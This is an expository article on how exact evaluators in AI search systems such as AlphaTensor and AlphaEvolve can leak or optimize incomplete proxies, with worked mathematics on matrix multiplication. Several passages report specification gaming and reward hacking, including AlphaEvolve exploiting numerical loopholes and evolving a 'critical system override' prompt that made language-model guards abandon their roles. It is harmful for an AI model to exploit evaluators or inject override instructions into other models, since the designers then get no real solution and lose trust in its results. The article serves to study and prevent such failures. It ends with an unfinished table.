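# Exactly verified proxies that miss what designers valued

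## Exact checks, scores and valued outcomes

Some automated searches rank candidates with a check that makes no mistakes. For example, a short program can confirm that an algorithm for multiplying two 4×4 matrices is correct and uses 48 multiplications, and no incorrect algorithm will pass, however long the search runs. But few people want a low multiplication count for its own sake. They may want faster matrix multiplication on a computer, smaller rounding errors, or a method that works for matrices of every size, and the algorithm with the lowest count can fall short on each of these.

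The *score* is the number that the search optimizes. An *exact check* is a procedure that decides without error whether a candidate has the scored property. The *valued outcome* is what the designers or users wanted the result for. A *proxy* is a score that stands in for the valued outcome. An *unscored quality* is a property that people care about but that the score does not include.

### The search loop

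In most of the relevant systems, a search proposes candidates, a program scores them, and the next round starts from the best ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain this with a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The goal is to find a graph on 50 points with as many lines as possible but no triangles or closed loops of four lines. A simple search starts from a random graph, adds or removes a line, and keeps the change if the score goes up. The score is the number of lines minus a penalty for any triangle or four-line loop.

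The newer systems apply the loop to programs that generate graphs. A large language model writes many slightly different versions of a program, an evaluator program runs each version and scores the resulting graph, and the higher-scoring versions go back to the model to be rewritten again. Each candidate takes far more computation than flipping one line, but the best mathematical objects often have short descriptions in code, so the search may need to try far fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used a variant in which the evolving program is itself a search routine with a time limit, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to the language model then starts a fast search through millions of candidates. Nobody looks at those candidates one by one, so if the evaluator has a flaw, the search has millions of chances to find it.

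Most of the cases come from four systems. AlphaTensor (DeepMind, 2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of their entries. It encoded the task as a three-dimensional array of numbers and took the array apart in a series of moves, each representing one multiplication (Chen and Jiang, 2026, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*). AlphaDev (DeepMind, 2023) built short routines, mostly for sorting a few numbers, one processor instruction at a time. Its score combined the correctness of the output on test inputs with either the program's length or its measured running time.

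FunSearch, also from 2023, had a language model rewrite a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines while a fixed program scored the results. It became known for finding large cap sets (collections of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line) in particular dimensions. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. Its uses range from pure mathematics to data-centre scheduling, where one of its heuristics recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

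The user's goal affects this loop only through the score. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) states that AlphaEvolve "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness". The harness is the fixed code that runs and scores each candidate.

### Two gaps

A high score can fail to deliver the valued outcome for two different reasons. The evaluator may contain a *leaky check*, which passes candidates that lack the property it is meant to test, so the score it returns differs from the one the designer intended. Or the score may be an *incomplete objective*, which omits part of what people wanted even if the evaluator calculates it perfectly.

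Engineers make a related distinction between verification and validation. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, described verification as checking whether a team is building the product right, and validation as checking whether it is building the right product. An insulin pump that delivers exactly the dose in its specification passes verification, even if that dose is wrong for children. To find the error, someone has to compare the specification with what children need.

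An exact check fully verifies a candidate against the score, but it does not validate the score as a measure of what the designers valued. A leaky check is a fault in the checker itself, which is software that fails to meet its own specification. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also separates verification from validation. Once the checker is correct, the code that proposes candidates can safely range from hard-coded patterns to randomized tinkering, but a mathematician still has to design harnesses whose scores "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

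### How a check leaks

Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system would find loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. Their main example is an evaluator that approximates a global constraint, such as requiring a function to be positive everywhere, with a discrete version.

An invented function shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the task is to find a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 that never drops below zero and has the smallest possible area under it. No honest candidate can have an area below 0. The evaluator calculates the area from a formula, but it tests the condition f(x) ≥ 0 only at the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now consider

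f(x) = 1 − c·sin²(10πx).

At each of the eleven points the sine is zero, so f equals 1 and the candidate passes whatever the value of c. Halfway between two grid points the squared sine is 1 and f equals 1 − c. The area of f is 1 − c/2. With c = 3, f falls to −2 between the points and the area is −0.5, which is impossible for a function that meets the condition. With c = 1000 the area is −499. The score no longer has a lower bound, and a search that keeps the best scorers will move toward large c as soon as it finds a candidate of this form.

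A finer grid only partly fixes the problem. Points at a spacing of 0.05 catch this function but still miss 1 − c·sin²(20πx). A reliable check needs a bound on how much the function can change between points. If its slope is never steeper than L and the grid spacing is h, then every x lies within h/2 of some grid point, so f(x) can be at most L·h/2 lower than the value there. An evaluator that requires f ≥ L·h/2 at the grid points, not just f ≥ 0, therefore never accepts a function that goes negative.

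For the function above, the steepest slope is 10πc. On the eleven-point grid, the new test accepts the function only when c is at most about 0.64, although the function is nonnegative up to c = 1. The test is sound, but it rejects some good candidates. With a spacing of 0.01 it accepts values up to about 0.86, and finer grids bring the limit closer to 1 but require more computation. The method also needs a proved bound on the slope, which is available for a formula but not for an arbitrary piece of code.

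The first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted was to find how large the smallest overlap between a function and its shifted copies can be, relative to the square of the function's total area. Mathematicians had already proved that the answer lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and calculated the integrals numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. With hindsight, they would have allowed only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes. This restricts the candidates instead of changing the test, and it works because a function that is constant on each step cannot vary unexpectedly between grid points.

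Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, a blog post on the same experiments, describes a search for a counterexample in geometry. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it, and the team used AlphaEvolve to look for a polygon that has no such vertex. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the points in almost the same place, where the distances were too close to tell apart. The version in the paper fixes the polygon's diameter at 1 and divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so that crowding points together makes the error larger. With that score, the search found polygons in which every vertex has three others equidistant from it, but none in which every vertex has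 four.

A check that tolerates small errors can still be reliable, but this depends less on the size of the tolerance than on whether a proof shows that an exact solution exists nearby. AlphaEvolve also looked for ways to place many unit spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, and it reached 593, one more than the previous record. Computer arithmetic left a small overlap between the spheres, but Georgiev and colleagues could apply simple mathematical results which show that a true arrangement exists nearby if the overlap is below roughly 10⁻²⁰. They had no such proof for their results on spherical designs, which are finite sets of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to some degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. There they accepted errors below 10⁻⁸, described the results as high-precision candidates, and left certification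 to future work.

### Closing the leak, and what it costs

Tao's general remedies are to use exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed upper and lower limits for every number, and to assume the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain. The worst-case approach was used for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass round a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions, and the evaluator started with a shape filling the corridor and removed whatever left the corridor along the way. If the evaluator checked only the listed positions, part of the sofa could pass through a wall between two of them. So the team smoothed the path into very small movements and counted only the pieces of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout.

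For a three-dimensional version of the problem, this conservative count gave a volume of at least 1.81, about 0.03 below the team's best estimate of the true volume, 1.84. This rigorous lower bound is still higher than the estimates for the two earlier designs, which were 1.74 and 1.77 by a similar method.

Searches often use inexact checks because exact arithmetic is slow. For a problem about where a function changes sign for the last time, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator with ordinary floating-point numbers, which they call leaky, and a slower one with exact fractions. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses floating point for the search and exact arithmetic to certify a bound on ω, the exponent that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply n×n matrices grows with n. AlphaEvolve rewrote a floating-point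 optimization program that took about five hours per run on one graphics processor. The researchers then rounded the solution to fractions, recalculated every derived quantity exactly, and replaced each logarithm with a fraction that errs on the safe side, so that numerical error cannot affect the certified bound.

A strict final check protects the published result, but it does less to help the search, which can use its whole budget on candidates that the check will reject.

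### What a stricter check cannot add

If the test never accepts a function that goes negative, the best possible score for the invented function is an area of exactly 0, which the function that is zero everywhere achieves. This function breaks no rule, but it is useless to someone who wanted, for example, a smooth bump for weighting data. Georgiev and colleagues had a similar problem, as their optimizer sometimes moved toward stable but trivial solutions that they wanted to avoid. If the designer adds a condition, such as f(0) = 1, the search will favour a very thin spike at 0. Adding such conditions changes the score but doesn't make the test of f(x) ≥ 0 any stricter, because that test was already perfect.

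Suppose two candidates have the same true score, but only one serves the valued outcome. Any procedure that calculates the score without error must return the same number for both, so more digits, exact fractions or a formal proof of the number cannot distinguish them. Designers have to add something new to the score, and deciding what to add requires knowing what people want.

A tiling experiment in the same paper shows this without any arithmetic error. The problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to place rectangular tiles on an n×n grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For n = 36 that is 45 tiles, while an easy construction uses 70. The evaluator counted tiles, gave an infinite penalty for any overlap, and added a smaller penalty for every row or column with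 the wrong number of uncovered squares. Its arithmetic was exact because it only had to count whole numbers.

Georgiev and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every n, but the evaluator ran the programs only on perfect squares (4, 9, 16 and so on). AlphaEvolve found the optimum for all perfect squares. When the team ran one of its programs on the other values of n, it was optimal for some and worse for the rest. A program that solved the problem for every n would have had the same score, so the instruction to cover every n had no effect on selection. The team is open about this choice and suggests searching over all n as a natural next experiment.

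*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* describes a less deliberate case. A ranking function assigns a value to each stage of a procedure, and if that value keeps falling in a suitable way, the procedure must end. The researchers wanted a function that measures how much of a geometric singularity remains. In their first few runs, the candidates "cheated" by using incidental information in the data, such as the number of certain geometric objects created so far. That number tracks the number of steps taken, so a function that subtracts it can fall as required while carrying no information about the singularity, and measuring the fall more precisely would not have revealed the problem.

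Some cases are hard to classify. Georgiev and colleagues also gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle with three doors and three guards, one truthful, one lying and one following a mixed rule. AlphaEvolve had to write two questions that would lead to the best prize, $110. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements. A logically perfect strategy scored only $83 because the guards kept getting convoluted questions wrong. AlphaEvolve then reworded its questions over many rounds. A commenter under Tao's post quotes from the paper an evolved prompt that won the full $110. It includes the announcement of a "critical system override" and an order for the guard to answer truthfully.

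The evaluator added up the winnings correctly, which suggests that the objective was incomplete, because it scored money when the designers wanted logic. But the guards were also part of the evaluator, and a guard that drops its role on request has malfunctioned, which suggests a leak. The paper lists unreliable queries to cheap models alongside leaky verifiers. Which label fits depends on what counts as part of the check, and this is often unclear when an evaluator contains language models.

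### Three things that people call exact

The word "exact" covers at least three kinds of check, and they do not give the same assurance.

An algebraic identity is the strongest kind of exact check. The product of two complex numbers, (a + bi)(c + di), has real part ac − bd and imaginary part ad + bc, which takes four multiplications of real numbers. An old trick needs only three, p = c(a + b), q = a(d − c) and r = b(c + d). The real part is then p − r and the imaginary part is p + q, as multiplying out the brackets confirms. That one calculation proves the trick correct for all values of a, b, c and d. Checks on schemes for matrix multiplication work the same way. The trick also raises the number of additions and subtractions from two to five, which a score that counts only multiplications would leave out.

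An exhaustive test reaches certainty by trying every case, so it needs a finite number of them. In a problem that arises from routing traffic around a ring-shaped network, a candidate is a pair of sequences with m numbers each, and its score depends on the best of 2ᵐ ways to choose between them. Georgiev and colleagues had the evaluator try them all. The winning candidate had m = 15, or 32,768 combinations, and raised the problem's known lower bound from 1.1 to 1.119. The test leaves no doubt about that candidate, but at m = 100 there would be far too many combinations to try.

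The third kind is a precise measurement of a statistic. In a three-dimensional problem about packing slanted prisms into a small volume, the same team estimated the volume by Monte Carlo sampling, scattering random points and counting the share that landed inside. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of points. If the prisms fill a tenth of the space, a million points give a typical error of 0.0003, and a hundred times as many points cut it to 0.00003. The typical error never reaches zero, and a search that compares thousands of candidates will tend to pick those whose volume was underestimated by chance.

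Running times are also measurements. A routine's running time, even when measured to a fraction of a nanosecond, describes only one processor under one set of inputs and conditions. Under the definition given at the start, only the identity and the exhaustive test are exact checks. Noise can make even a very fine measurement inaccurate, and the quantity measured can differ from the one people care about.

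### Specification gaming

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind defined *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the classic example, a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, researchers trained an agent to collect points in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, expecting it to learn to race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there indefinitely, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

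The CoastRunners score was correct, since the game does reward every target the boat hit. The crowded polygon points scored well because the evaluator got the distances wrong. People commonly use the same name for both cases, and the 2020 definition does not separate them. That definition depends heavily on the words "intended outcome", and researchers who have tried to formalize that idea have reached rival definitions.

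## Counting multiplications and measuring running time

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the usual way takes eight multiplications and four additions. Each entry of the product is a sum of two terms, for example c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to get all four entries from only seven products:

m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)  
m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁  
m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)  
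m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)  
m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂  
m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)  
m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of the product matrix are then

c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇  
c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅  
c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄  
c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

Multiplying out the brackets confirms each line. In c₁₂, for example, m₃ contributes a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ and m₅ contributes a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, so the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. The scheme saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions, so multiplying a single pair of 2×2 matrices of ordinary numbers takes 25 operations instead of the usual 12.

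The trade reduces the total work when the entries are themselves large matrices. Strassen's formulas always keep the factor from the first matrix on the left, so they still hold when a₁₁, b₁₁ and the rest are blocks of larger matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. Adding two m×m blocks takes m² operations, while multiplying them the usual way takes 2m³ − m². At m = 1,000, one block product takes about as many operations as 2,000 block additions, and Strassen's method avoids one product by using 14 extra additions.

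The same formulas work on each of the seven block products, and on the products inside those. Each halving of the block size multiplies the number of products by seven, and reducing N×N matrices to single numbers takes log₂N halvings. The total is 7^(log₂N) multiplications, which equals N^(log₂7), or about N^2.807. By the same argument, a scheme that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications gives a method for N×N matrices whose number of operations grows as N^(log_n R), as long as R is larger than n². The additions affect only the constant in front, so researchers looking for new schemes count multiplications.

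### Schemes as tensors

AlphaTensor decomposes an array of numbers called a tensor. For 2×2 matrices, the tensor is 4×4×4, and its three dimensions correspond to the entries of the first matrix, the second matrix and the product. A position holds a 1 if its entries from the first two matrices are multiplied together when computing its entry in the product. There are eight ones, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

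Each multiplication in a scheme corresponds to three short lists of numbers. The list u gives the combination of entries from the first matrix, v gives the combination from the second, and w gives the multiple of the result that goes into each entry of the product. For example, Strassen adds m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) to c₁₂ and c₂₂. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the lists for m₃ are u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1). Together they define an array whose number at position (i, j, k) is uᵢ·vⱼ·wₖ. This array has four nonzero numbers, and only one (a₁₁b₁₂ in c₁₂) belongs in the target. The arrays from the other six products have to cancel the remaining three.

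A scheme with R multiplications is therefore a set of R arrays of this kind that add up to the target. The smallest R for which such a set exists is the *tensor rank*. Any correct scheme proves that the rank is at most R, but ruling out smaller schemes takes a separate proof. Mathematicians proved in 1971 that 2×2 matrices need at least seven multiplications. For 3×3 matrices, the best known scheme has had 23 multiplications since 1976, while the best lower bound that holds in every number system is 19. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that 23 multiplications are necessary in one number system, arithmetic modulo 2.

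### AlphaTensor's game

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a single-player game for AlphaTensor. The game starts with the target tensor. At each move, AlphaTensor picks lists u, v and w, and the program subtracts the corresponding array from what is left. Every move earns a reward of −1, so the best strategy reaches an array of zeros in as few moves as possible.

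If the array is zero after R moves, the R subtracted arrays add up to the target, which is the definition of a correct scheme. The lists contain only small whole numbers, for example from −2 to 2, so the subtraction involves no rounding. For 4×4 matrices, the check compares 4,096 whole numbers. The number of moves equals the number of multiplications, so the total reward is also exact.

A game that reaches the move limit with a nonzero remainder gets an extra penalty equal to an upper bound on the remainder's rank. Without this penalty, the system could score better by stopping at the limit than by completing a longer scheme. The bound comes from a standard way of decomposing the remainder, so stopping at the limit loses as many points as finishing with that decomposition would.

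### The records

In arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor found a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications, while applying Strassen's scheme twice takes 7² = 49. Because 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2, an unwanted term vanishes whenever it appears an even number of times. For example, (x + y)² = x² + y² is true modulo 2, but for real numbers it is wrong by 2xy. The 47-multiplication scheme is correct for matrices of bits but gives wrong answers for the real-valued matrices in physics simulations or neural networks.

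AlphaTensor also set records in ordinary arithmetic. Its scheme for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix uses 76 multiplications, compared with 80 for the previous best scheme and 100 for the usual method. These schemes have whole-number coefficients, so they work in any number system. But for 4×4 matrices of real numbers, AlphaTensor did not find a scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications.

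AlphaEvolve reached 48 multiplications in May 2025 with a scheme that uses complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) point out in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar complex scheme in 2024. AlphaEvolve's scheme also gives exact results for real matrices, according to a passage from its paper quoted in *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a programming forum thread. But a complex multiplication takes three real ones even with the best trick, so 48 of them can require 144 real multiplications, while the usual method needs 64. When the scheme is applied recursively, the numbers stay complex at every level, so this factor of three applies only once and increases the constant without changing the exponent.

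Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers within weeks. Their *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives an equivalent scheme with rational coefficients, which works in any number system that allows division by 2. The record was still 48 in October 2026. A catalogue at the University of Lille lists 48 as the best known rank, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses finding a scheme with 47 or fewer multiplications over the complex numbers as an open problem.

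A scheme can use the fewest known multiplications for its matrix size without giving the lowest known exponent. The mathematics blog cp4space (2022) noted that none of AlphaTensor's schemes seemed to beat the exponent of 2.7743 that follows from an older scheme by Smirnov, which multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 one with 40 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications gives 2.7925, which is also higher than Smirnov's. Theoretical methods, which nobody runs in practice, give much lower exponents. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of OpenAI's recent bound of 9/4.

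### What the other operations cost

The exponent only decides the comparison for large enough N, and how large depends on the operations that the score leaves out. If a scheme for n×n matrices has R multiplications and a other operations, and the recursion goes all the way down to single numbers, the total cost is

(1 + a/(R − n²))·N^(log_n R) − (a/(R − n²))·N².

*A 52-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3 x 3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) proves this by induction. For Strassen's scheme, the constant in front is 1 + 18/(7 − 4) = 7. Shmuel Winograd's variant, with 15 additions, lowers it to 6. For the usual method, with eight multiplications and four additions, it is 1 + 4/(8 − 4) = 2. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic list the same three constants in *Fast and accurate subcubic matrix multiplication* (2025).

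Setting two leading terms equal gives the size at which one method overtakes the other. For Strassen against the usual method, 2N³ = 7N^2.807 gives N^0.193 = 3.5, so N is about 670. The table does the same for two programs that carry out the 48-multiplication scheme, the first from 2025 and the second from Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*.

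| Method | Multiplications | Other operations | Leading term | Overtakes usual method near N = | Overtakes Winograd near N = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, 2×2 | 8 | 4 | 2N³ | – | – |
| Strassen, 2×2 | 7 | 18 | 7N^2.807 | 670 | never |
| Winograd, 2×2 | 7 | 15 | 6N^2.807 | 300 | – |
| 4×4, 2025 program | 48 | 315 | 10.84N^2.7925 | 3,450 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 4×4, October 2026 program | 48 | 204 | 7.375N^2.7925 | 540 | 1.06 million |

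A search that counts multiplications would give the two 4×4 programs the same score, but the 2026 program overtakes Winograd's method at a size about 200 billion times smaller than the other program does. The programs' shared exponent differs from Winograd's by only 0.015, so N has to grow enormously to make up for a small difference in the constant. Even the smaller crossover size is impractical, since a single matrix with 1.06 million rows and columns takes about 9 terabytes in standard double precision.

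Dumas, Pernet and colleagues got from 315 operations to 204 by searching among equivalent versions of the scheme, which all have 48 multiplications but different coefficients. The number of nonzero coefficients is a natural guide, because each zero coefficient means one term fewer to add. The version with the fewest, 624, needed 230 operations, while one with 760 needed only 204, partly because more of its factors were single matrix entries, which take no additions. Selecting by this second proxy therefore also led to the wrong version.

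Another technique lowers the constants further. The program converts the input matrices once into coordinates where the sums are shorter, runs the recursion, and converts the result back. Mårtensson and Stankovski Wagner (2026), in *On Why and How to Minimize the Arithmetic Complexity*, credit Karstadt and Schwartz with using this technique to reduce Strassen's method to 12 additions, which makes its constant 5. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues reduced the constant for the 48-multiplication scheme to 5.667. Counting only leading terms, the 48-multiplication scheme starts to need fewer operations than Strassen's near N = 4,500. The conversions still add a significant number of operations at that size, and including them moves the crossover past 20,000.

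A smaller constant can also mean more work on small matrices. One of the converted versions has a constant of 6.08 but takes 321 operations for a single 4×4 product. The ordinary program with 204 additions and scalings takes 252, and the usual method takes 112.

### How much the crossovers depend on their assumptions

These crossovers are based on the assumptions that every operation takes the same time, moving data takes no time, and the recursion continues down to single numbers. The last assumption is the easiest to drop, because a program can apply a scheme once or twice and then multiply the blocks with a fast routine for the usual method.

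If Strassen's scheme is used only once, on blocks of size m = N/2, it saves one block product, or 2m³ − m² operations, and adds 14 block additions of m² operations each. It therefore uses fewer operations overall when 2m − 1 is more than 14, which happens from N = 16 rather than 670.

The same calculation applies to the 48-multiplication scheme. The natural comparison is Winograd's method applied twice, which takes 49 block products and, in the best program that Dumas, Pernet and colleagues cite, 156 other operations. The 48-multiplication program saves one block product but needs 48 more block additions, so it uses fewer operations once 2m − 1 exceeds 48, which, with m = N/4, happens at N = 100. The crossover of 1.06 million is correct for full recursion, but it is a poor guide for a program that stops after one step.

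The saving is still small, because removing one of 49 block products can cut the operations by at most about 2%. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues do not claim that any of their programs runs faster, and they leave timing experiments to future work.

### Putting running time into the reward

Fawzi and colleagues knew that the number of multiplications does not determine the running time. AlphaTensor had found more than 14,000 schemes with 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, no two of them related by a symmetry such as reordering the factors. With a reward of −1 per move, they all score −49. In a second experiment, the team therefore had the program turn the scheme into code whenever a game reached the zero tensor, time it on real hardware, and subtract a multiple of the running time from the reward. The program timed only schemes that had passed the exact check.

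The test multiplied two 8,192×8,192 matrices, each cut into 16 blocks of size 2,048. The program applied the 4×4 scheme once and used existing fast routines for the block products. The team ran the search separately for an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and Google's TPU v2, a chip designed for machine learning. The resulting schemes used the same number of multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice, and more additions, but they ran faster than Strassen's on the hardware they were tuned for.

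Jed Brown (2022), in a post to the mailing list of the matrix software library BLIS, read the timings in the paper's supplement as showing Strassen's method 7–9% faster than the standard routine, and the tuned schemes a few percent faster than Strassen's on TPUs. These gains are much smaller than one would predict by counting multiplications. Strassen's method applied twice does 49 block products instead of 64, so it would be about 31% faster if only the products affected running time.

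Memory traffic is a likelier cause of the shortfall than the arithmetic of the additions, which is too small to explain it. Strassen's method applied twice needs 198 block additions, and at this size they make up about 0.1% of all operations. Multiplying two blocks of size 2,048 takes about 17 billion operations on 12.6 million numbers read or written, or some 1,400 operations per number if each number moves only once. Adding two blocks takes one operation for every three numbers moved. Processors of this kind can do many operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle during an addition. Done one at a time, the 198 additions would read or write 594 blocks, while the 49 products need to move at least 147.

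A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processor, can reduce this traffic by fusing operations. Suppose a scheme must compute X + Y − Z from three blocks. Without fusion, the processor reads X and Y, writes their sum to memory, then reads the sum and Z and writes the result, which moves six blocks. With fusion, it reads X, Y and Z once and writes only the result, which moves four. So a scheme with more additions can move less data if its additions are easy to fuse. Fawzi and colleagues attribute their result to their compiler, XLA, which could efficiently fuse the operations in the tuned schemes.

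This also helps explain why the gains depended on the device. The tuned schemes stayed faster on matrices larger than 8,192, but a scheme tuned for one processor did less well on the other. A different compiler, or a later version of XLA that groups operations differently, could plausibly change the ranking again. Noise was not the main problem, since the team reported medians over 200 runs with a standard deviation below 0.4 percentage points.

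Comparisons with other software are harder to interpret. Brown recalled that an implementation of Strassen's method within BLIS had gained more than 10% on ordinary processors for square matrices, compared with the 7–9% in DeepMind's timings. He thought the hardware or the implementation could be responsible. The difference between these two versions of Strassen's method is about as large as AlphaTensor's advantage over Strassen's, so it is hard to attribute that advantage to the scheme rather than the software around it.

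## Counting multiplications and numerical accuracy

Strassen's scheme is correct for all numbers, but a computer cannot store every number exactly. Double precision, the usual format for scientific work, keeps 53 binary digits of each number (about 16 decimal digits) and rounds the result of every operation to the nearest number it can store. The relative error of a single operation is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, a limit called the machine precision, ε.

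Near 10¹⁷, the numbers that double precision can store are 16 apart. It cannot store 1 − 10¹⁷, so it rounds the result to −10¹⁷. Strassen's scheme computes the top-right entry of a 2×2 product as

c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

With a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 10¹⁷, the computer does the following:

b₁₂ − b₂₂ = 1 − 10¹⁷, which rounds to −10¹⁷  
m₃ = 1 × (−10¹⁷) = −10¹⁷  
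m₅ = (1 + 0) × 10¹⁷ = 10¹⁷  
c₁₂ = −10¹⁷ + 10¹⁷ = 0

The true value is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = 1, and the usual method returns 1. The bottom row of the first matrix does not affect this entry, so the first matrix could be the identity, which should leave the second matrix unchanged.

When the entries differ less in size, the result loses only some of its digits. With b₁₂ = 0.1 and b₂₂ = 10⁸, the scheme returns about 0.099999994, which is correct to seven digits.

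The proof that the scheme is correct regroups terms so that a₁₁b₂₂ cancels, but with rounding, the result depends on how the terms are grouped. AlphaTensor's exact check verifies only the algebra, so a correct scheme passes no matter how many digits of accuracy it loses in use.

### Errors in an entry and errors in the matrix

An answer of 0 instead of 1 is a 100% error in that entry, but it is negligible compared with the whole matrix. The largest number in the problem is 10¹⁷, and rounding a number of that size can cause an error of up to 8.

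The usual method comes with an entry-wise guarantee. If ĉᵢⱼ is the computed value of an entry and K is the number of terms in its sum, then, ignoring much smaller terms in ε²,

|ĉᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ| ≤ K·ε·(|aᵢ₁||b₁ⱼ| + … + |aᵢₖ||bₖⱼ|), with the sum running up to k = K.

In the usual method, an entry's rounding error comes only from the products that define it. If none of them is negative, the entry's relative error is at most Kε. The entry can still lose digits when large positive and negative products cancel. Strassen's scheme also uses a₁₁b₂₂ to compute c₁₂, though it isn't part of that entry's definition, and the rounding error from this term remains after the term cancels.

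Fast schemes have a weaker, norm-wise guarantee. It limits the error in every entry of the product to f(K)·ε·‖A‖·‖B‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest absolute value in A and f depends on the scheme. This limit is the same for small entries as for large ones.

*Improving the Numerical Stability of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ballard, Benson and colleagues, 2015) cites a 1975 result by Webb Miller showing that this loss is unavoidable. Any method that meets the entry-wise bound for N×N matrices needs at least N³ arithmetic operations, so a method that uses even one level of a fast scheme no longer meets the bound. A search that rewards fewer multiplications therefore cannot find a fast scheme that keeps the usual method's guarantee.

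### Two numbers that bound the error

Fast schemes can still differ greatly in norm-wise error. Ballard and colleagues bound this error with two numbers computed directly from the lists u, v and w that define a scheme.

The *stability factor*, E, limits how large the intermediate numbers can become. Each product has a size, which is the sum of the absolute values in u multiplied by the sum of the absolute values in v. The total for an output entry is the sum of the sizes of the products that contribute to it, each weighted by the absolute value of its coefficient in w. E is the largest of these totals.

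In Strassen's scheme, c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇. The product m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) contributes 2 × 2 = 4, and m₄, m₅ and m₇ contribute 2, 2 and 4, for a total of 12. The total is also 12 for c₂₂ and 4 for each off-diagonal entry, so E = 12. In the usual method, each entry is the sum of two plain products, so E = 2.

The *prefactor*, Q, reflects how many roundings can accumulate. Each output entry has a value equal to the number of products that contribute to it plus the largest number of nonzero coefficients that any one of those products has in u and v together. Q is the largest of these values, which is 4 + 4 = 8 for Strassen's scheme and 2 + 2 = 4 for the usual method.

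Suppose a program applies a scheme for L levels and then multiplies the remaining blocks the usual way. If K₀ is the number of columns in the scheme's first matrix (2 for Strassen's), the bound is

‖Ĉ − C‖ ≤ (K/K₀ᴸ + Q·L)·(K/K₀ᴸ)·Eᴸ·‖A‖·‖B‖·ε,

again ignoring terms in ε². Q is only multiplied by the number of levels, but E is raised to that power, so it soon dominates. An extra level of Strassen's scheme multiplies Eᴸ by 12 and halves the block size K/K₀ᴸ, which appears twice. On large matrices the bound therefore grows by a factor of about 12/4 = 3 per level. The table shows the number in front of ‖A‖·‖B‖·ε for matrices of size 4,096.

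| Levels of Strassen's scheme | Number in front | Relative to no levels |
|---|---|---|
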